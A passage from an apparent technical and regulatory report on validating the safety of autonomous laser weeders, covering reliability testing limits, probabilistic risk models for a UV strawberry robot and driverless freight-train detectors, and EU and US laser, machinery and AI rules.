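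Some engineers hoped to avoid this by fixing bugs one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. At that pace, they would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Tests can also run faster than real life. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing by their formula. An interlock benefits somewhat from this, because people approach a weeder far less often than a flight computer reads its sensors. But a trial with a person takes a minute, and a simulated trial is only as accurate as its model of the person.

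A long run without failures is only weak evidence of future reliability. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, after 1,000 hours without a failure the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that adding other evidence, such as a careful development process, raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not to ultra-high levels. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest".

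Proving that two channels fail independently would cut the trials needed from millions to thousands, but Butler and Finelli show why independence has to be proven. In their example, three programs run once a second, each fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority vote. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently, but without independence the rate could be as high as about once in 100 hours.

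Testing may not reveal whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Engineers testing them for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure.

### A strawberry robot with an ultraviolet lamp

When designers can't run enough trials, they can calculate the risk from a model. Adam, Ye and colleagues did this in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) for a robot that drives along strawberry rows at night and shines UV-C, a short-wave ultraviolet light, on the plants to control mildew. The light harms eyes, and an earlier analysis had found that the danger was greatest at the end of a row, when the robot moves to the next row and a worker approaches from the side.

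The study divides the area around the robot into three zones: green beyond 7 metres, yellow from 3 to 7, and red within 3. It counts anyone who enters the red zone as injured. Three linked models describe the person, the robot and the detector. At each step the person may come closer, and the robot pauses if the detector finds them. The robot spends about ten times as long driving along rows as changing between them.

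The person's behaviour depends on their awareness of the danger:

| Awareness | Approaches the robot | Enters yellow | Enters red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately approaching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less aware | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Aware | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The model checker PRISM then calculates

$$P_{=?}\,[\,\text{F}\,(\text{person in red} \land \text{robot changing rows} \land \text{step} = t)\,],$$

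where F means "eventually". The permit example asked whether a bad state is possible at all. This query asks how likely it is at a given step.

| Detector | Finds people in green | Finds people in yellow | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or broken | 0% | 0% | Above 0.1 |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | Above 0.01, about 10 times lower than with none |
| High performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times lower than with none |

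Greater awareness also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level. Adam and colleagues equate the two reductions with *safety integrity levels* 1 and 2, out of four, in the industrial standard IEC 61508. PRISM also confirmed that the model could never reach a state with no next step.

The result depends mainly on the detector's accuracy, which the study assumed. Supporting the assumed 99% would take about 300 trials in each zone without a miss. The model also treats repeated misses of the same person as independent, which real misses usually aren't. The study assumed the percentages for human behaviour too. Treating everyone in the red zone as injured is cautious for a lamp, but a laser's reflections can be dangerous well beyond 3 metres.

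The comparison between detectors is more reliable than the probabilities. It is useful early on, when a designer is choosing between a better sensor and better warning signs. A 100-fold reduction in a model isn't enough to qualify a detector for level 2, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware and how engineers develop it.

### A freight train with six detectors

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) reach a far lower number in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, which covers driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour. Their target is less than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours.

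Each detection module has two cameras with separate processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and either can report an obstacle. If each misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss

$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016.$$

The train carries three such modules, trained differently, and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. With an obstacle or a badly degraded picture twice a day, the rate of missed obstacles is

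$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour},$$

about 300 times better than the target. One module alone would miss about 1.3 obstacles in 10,000 hours by the same formula, although the paper prints a figure half as large.

Six mediocre detectors thus combine into an excellent one if their misses are independent. If 5% of each channel's misses had a cause common to all six, the train would miss an obstacle about every 6,000 hours, roughly 500,000 times as often as calculated. To meet the target, no more than about 1 in 33,000 of each channel's misses can have such a common cause.

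Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test whether two channels are independent. Software identifies the pixels that determined each channel's decision, and a standard statistical test (chi-squared) checks whether the two channels' choices are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network. This could expose channels that work alike, but two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person behind a bush. A test that finds no relation also can't rule out one as weak as 1 in 33,000. Showing directly how rarely both channels miss the same obstacle would take about 2.5 million obstacles without such a miss.

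Bad weather affects all six cameras. The study assumes that at least one channel in a module will detect fog or snow and stop the train. It also assumes that strict development has removed all other hardware and software defects. It suggests adding radar or lidar to reduce the risk further.

The study uses the *coupon collector's problem* (how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set) to search for kinds of obstacle that the network doesn't recognise. Engineers sort the obstacles the network recognises into families, then draw random pictures until every family has appeared. With 50 equally common families, this takes about 225 pictures on average. They then calculate how many more pictures they need to find an overlooked family, if one exists. Finding a family that makes up 1 picture in 10,000 takes 10,000 pictures on average, and the method can't find a family that is missing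 from the collection.

The calculation leaves out false stops. On a weeder, six channels that each wrongly report a person in 0.1% of cycles would cause about 48 false stops a minute.

### After the software changes

All this evidence applies only to the version of the machine that was tested. If a grower retrains the targeting classifier, the interlock stays the same, but how often the machine aims at people, and which people it aims at, may change. For example, a classifier newly trained to recognise a broad-leaved weed might start to target green gloves.

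| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New targeting classifier | How often it aims at people; joint misses; stop time if it shares a processor with the interlock |
| New human-detection network | All detection trials, joint misses and stop time |
| New or moved camera | Detection trials, faults and stop time |
| Edited interlock program | Model checking, faults and stop time |
| New shutter or driver | Faults and stop time |
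| New crop or season | Detection trials in those conditions |

A grower can't repeat a field trial after every update, but the weeder could run part of the test itself. Before accepting a new classifier, it could run the classifier on 3,000 stored pictures of people and count how often it would request a shot at a person. This takes half a minute at 100 pictures a second. If the count is higher than it was for the old version, the weeder keeps the old version. The manufacturer has to keep these pictures out of the training data, and the test can't reveal mistakes about people unlike those pictured.

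A new human-detection network needs much more testing. Butler and Finelli treat each corrected program as a new one, and by that rule 3,000 clean trials of the old network don't count towards the new one. Gleirscher and colleagues also restart their test runs after retraining, using new families of obstacles. Replaying recorded encounters quickly finds people whom the old network detected and the new one misses, but if developers keep tuning the network to those recordings, the test will gradually become too easy.

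That is a reason to update the human-detection network rarely, but the National Academies note that machines in open surroundings keep encountering new things, so developers have to keep collecting examples and retraining. A manufacturer could address both concerns by gathering new cases all year, releasing one new network before each season and running the full trials on it.

Near misses in the logs can weaken a safety claim even when nobody is hurt. Suppose a detection channel passed 3,000 trials without a miss, which supported the claim that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. During the next season it misses four of 2,000 people, but the other channel detects all four and nobody is hurt. The combined record of four misses in 5,000 encounters is still below 1 in 1,000. But at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1 in 550, so the evidence no longer supports the claim.

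If earlier trials showed that the second channel misses 30% of the people the first one misses, a log of four near misses probably omits one or two people whom neither channel detected.

The manufacturer can narrow the conditions in the claim before it has a better detector. If all four misses happened at dusk, that same week it can raise the minimum light level for firing, and lower it again only after new trials at dusk.

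## What laser, machinery and AI rules require

To sell an autonomous weeder with a class 4 laser in the European Union and the United States, a company must follow separate rules on lasers, machinery and, in the EU, artificial intelligence. These rules are strict about housings and broken parts but much vaguer about a working sensor that fails to detect a person. None of them appears to set a minimum detection rate for people.

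### The class depends on the light that gets out

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates laser products in the US under a rule that covers almost all of those made since August 1976. In the current text, eCFR's *Laser products*, a product's class depends on the strongest laser light a person could be exposed to while it operates, not on the power of the laser inside. A metal cutter with a kilowatt laser in a sealed cabinet can therefore be class 1, the same class as a DVD player. The international standard IEC 60825-1 classifies products the same way.

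The US rule requires a housing that prevents human access to light above the class 1 limit wherever the product can work without that access. A laser weeder's beam doesn't need to reach people to kill weeds, so its maker can't leave the laser uncovered because an open frame is cheaper. Where access is unavoidable, the light must stay within the lowest class that lets the machine work.

The open underside makes class 1 hard to reach. For lasers this powerful, access includes both a hand or an eye in the beam and light that "any single introduced flat surface" could reflect out through an opening. A piece of glass under the weeder, for example, could reflect light out through the gap beneath the skirt. Flexible strips might close the gap on a test bench, but the rule applies for the product's useful life, so the maker also has to allow for worn strips.

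If a technician can remove a laser system that works on its own, that system is a separate laser product and needs its own class. A class 1 weeder could therefore contain class 4 modules.

One laser design can serve both the US and international markets. Under the policy in *Laser Products* (2023), the FDA doesn't intend to enforce parts of its own rule where a product meets the comparable clauses in the third edition of IEC 60825-1, the international standard.

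### What an open beam adds

Once dangerous light can get out, a class 4 product needs several extra controls. Cover switches apply to every class.

| US requirement | What it does | On a weeder |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on removable covers | Block the beam when someone opens a cover; a second switch or a lock if one failure could expose people to strong light | Service panels |
| Remote connector | Blocks the beam unless two terminals are joined | Could carry a stop signal from a sensor |
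| Removable key | Prevents operation without the key | Keeps untrained people from starting the laser |
| Warning light or sound | Signals during emission, and early enough beforehand for people to avoid exposure | A warning before firing begins, since nobody could react to one before each pulse |

The rule uses "safety interlock" only for devices on the housing, such as cover switches, and doesn't require a laser weeder to detect people. Workplace laser standards add duties for employers, such as controlling who enters the area and supplying goggles, but a grower has little control over who crosses a field.

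The remote connector suits a human-detection channel because a cut wire stops the beam. But the US rule also requires a manual reset before a class 4 laser can restart after a stop through this connector. With the 16 false stops a minute calculated earlier, somebody would have to reset the weeder about every four seconds. Designers should therefore handle brief vetoes in the permit logic and keep the connector for lockouts. European machinery law, however, lets an automatic machine restart by itself if this creates no danger.

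### Europe's machinery law changes in January

A 2006 directive governs machinery in the EU until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Weeders that the maker has already put on the EU market under the directive can stay on sale, but units first put on the market after that date must meet the new rules.

The regulation covers both self-driving and tractor-mounted weeders, although it excludes most tractors. It also excludes weapons and machinery built specially for military or police use, so it doesn't apply to the counter-drone laser. It may also exclude a home mosquito laser as a household appliance.

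The Machinery Regulation requires lasers to be designed so that they don't emit accidentally and so that neither the direct beam nor reflected or scattered light damages health. It makes no exception for rare reflections, but a maker who can't fully meet a requirement with current technology only has to come as close as possible. The maker must first try to remove a hazard, then add protection, and only then rely on warnings. A maker who wants to depend on sensors should therefore be ready to explain why a tighter housing or a safer wavelength wasn't possible.

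Depending on its risk assessment, an autonomous machine must either work inside an enclosed, protected zone or detect any nearby person, domestic animal or obstacle that could create a risk, or both. Where relevant, it also needs a remote supervisor who can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may start it only when they can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.

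The regulation gives no distance for "nearby". A few metres may be enough for a machine that can only run someone over, but a laser reflection from glass can stay dangerous for 11 metres. The regulation's specific requirements for protective devices also concern moving parts, and a laser beam isn't a moving part. A designer who read them literally could stop the wheels when a sensor fails and leave the laser on. That would still break the general requirement that a fault in the control system must not create a dangerous situation, so this gap is mostly in the wording.

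Another provision bars both the machine and its operator from changing settings or rules if the change could create a danger. This matters when a grower retrains the targeting classifier with a few pictures. The maker can defend the retraining feature if the interlock works whatever the classifier does, but the defence is much weaker if the interlock relies on the classifier.

The regulation also requires a log of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep records of their software's safety decisions for a year. With one 100-byte record per pulse, a laser firing 480,000 pulses an hour would produce only 48 megabytes of records an hour. Storing the images used for those decisions would take far more space.

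### Rating the weeder's interlock

The Machinery Regulation sets no failure rates. Engineers usually take them from ISO 13849, a standard that rates machines' safety functions from *performance level* a (lowest) to e (highest). The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm.

An injury from the weeder's laser is rated serious because retinal damage may be permanent. Exposure is infrequent if someone comes within reach once every ten hours. Avoiding the harm is hardly possible because the beam is invisible and exceeds the MPE in less than a microsecond. These ratings give level d. If a crew weeds by hand beside the machine all day, exposure becomes frequent and the level rises to e.

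IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. For functions that have to act often, the two scales line up like this:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours | – |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 in 330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours | SIL 3 |

ISO 13849 lets designers lower the required performance level by one step if they can justify that the dangerous event is unlikely. This is hard to justify for a new kind of machine that has no accident record. Makers of farm machinery can also use ISO 25119, which has a similar scale.

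These failure rates cover random faults, such as a transistor that sticks on. If a network overlooks a crouching worker while working as built, no part has failed, so the calculation doesn't include the miss. If the hardware meets level d but the network misses 1 person in 100, and someone comes within reach every ten hours, the network will miss a person about every 1,000 hours. That is a thousand times the maximum hardware failure rate for that level. The standard also requires designers to guard against design mistakes, but it has no method for converting a network's misses into a performance level.

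### Standards for sensors and farm robots

IEC 61496 covers light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices. Testers check whether the sensor detects test pieces of a stated size. This works well for a sensor that reacts to anything solid, but it is a poor test for a network that has to recognise people, because it doesn't check whether the network recognises someone who is crouching or wearing a spray suit. The standard was also written mainly for factories.

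IEC TS 62998 is a better fit for a field. It deals with sensors for protecting people that IEC 61496 doesn't fully cover, including outdoor sensors and combinations of sensors. It is a technical specification, which standards bodies publish when a subject isn't ready for a full standard.

ISO 18497, revised in 2024, covers partly automated and autonomous farm machines. Its four parts deal with design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. The standard should help with the weeder's driving, but the laser needs a separate analysis because it can injure people the machine never touches.

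### Who has to check a trained detector

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers of most machines assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* notes that six higher-risk categories require an outside assessment. Two of the six concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A weeder's human-detection channel might fall into one of the six categories, although the weeder itself doesn't.

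| Part of the weeder | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Its maker, if it follows official EU standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise an outside body |
| Built-in detector that keeps learning after sale | An outside body, for that system only |
| Built-in network whose training ended before sale | Disputed |
| Targeting classifier with no safety role | The weeder's maker, as part of the whole machine |

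Most designers would choose a detector that stops learning before it is deployed, because changes in the field would invalidate its tests. Whether such a detector counts as self-evolving is disputed. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. On this reading, almost every safety function based on machine learning needs an outside assessment.

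The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests changes after the sale. But under the narrower reading, oddly, a company that sells a simple light curtain might need an outside assessment, while a weeder's maker could approve its own neural network, which is much harder to verify.

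Industry groups cited this uncertainty in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), which also warned that people might interpret and apply the new rules differently. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the groups represent makers of construction, garden, machine-tool and materials-handling equipment. They wanted the outside assessments to start at least 24 months after the European Commission settled the meaning in its official guide.

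The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. According to IBF Solutions, ETUC argues that machines that use AI for a safety function are high-risk for good reason, and that outside assessment is crucial to their safe operation. The industry groups dropped the AI part of their request in early 2026 without giving a reason. A version posted by the farm-machinery association CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), covers only cybersecurity.

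A company can't easily plan an assessment when nobody has settled whether it needs one, but a delay would have removed the outside check just as the first of these detectors reached the market. A weeder's maker can avoid the question by ordering an outside assessment anyway, which would also give growers and insurers better evidence than the company's own claims.

### The AI Act hands over to machinery law

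The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the rules for machinery in July. It defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A human-detection network qualifies. Software used only for automation or better performance doesn't, unless its failure would endanger someone.

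Whether the targeting classifier is a safety component depends on whether an independent interlock stops every dangerous shot. If it does, a classifier that mistakes a boot for a weed only wastes a pulse, but without the interlock the same mistake can injure someone, which makes the classifier a safety component. Separating the interlock from the classifier therefore has a legal benefit as well as a technical one.

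The amendment also exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

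The Machinery Regulation starts to apply 18 months before that deadline. A weeder sold between the two dates must meet the general safety rules, but the specific requirements for AI may not exist yet. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on preventing occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that how well the change works will depend on what the Commission writes.

For now, engineers have ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI systems by their role and by how well existing safety methods work for them. A network that can stop the laser by itself has the most demanding role. The targeting classifier is outside the safety function, so its role is less demanding, but it still needs attention because it affects how often the interlock has to act. The report is only advisory. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to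 set requirements.

### The missing detection rate

Level d doesn't translate directly into a detection rate. If a regulator also applied the level's limit of one failure in a million hours to missed people, and counted everyone within reach (one person every ten hours, as before), the channel could miss at most 1 person in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a miss.

If the machine aims at 1 in 10,000 of the people who come near, and only the people it aims at count, the channel may miss 1 in 10 of them. About 30 trials would be enough to test this, but they would have to use people who fool the classifier. The two requirements differ by a factor of 10,000, and no rule appears to settle which one applies. The easier one also depends on a classifier that the grower can retrain.

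The dispute has been about AI in machinery generally, and IBF Solutions' account of it mentions no proposal for a standard on open laser beams. The case against such a standard is that the Machinery Regulation already makes the manufacturer responsible for every relevant risk, on any kind of farm. A single fixed rate could be too strict for a sealed housing and too lenient for a machine that fires across a field.

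That is a reason to avoid setting one number for all machines, but not to leave the choice entirely to each maker. Aviation has a standard, SAE's AS6029B, for judging whether a laser's protection of aircraft works. A similar standard for laser weeders could set the test conditions and require a detection rate under each one. It could also define how to count encounters, so companies couldn't reach the same performance level by making different assumptions.

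The new machinery requirements could partly fill the gap. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy in the instructions, and the Commission has to carry such requirements over into the machinery rules. A buyer could then compare the declared detection rates of two weeders, even if the law set no minimum. But the duty would apply only to high-risk systems, so it might not cover a weeder whose network stopped learning before sale if the narrower reading of "self-evolving" prevails.
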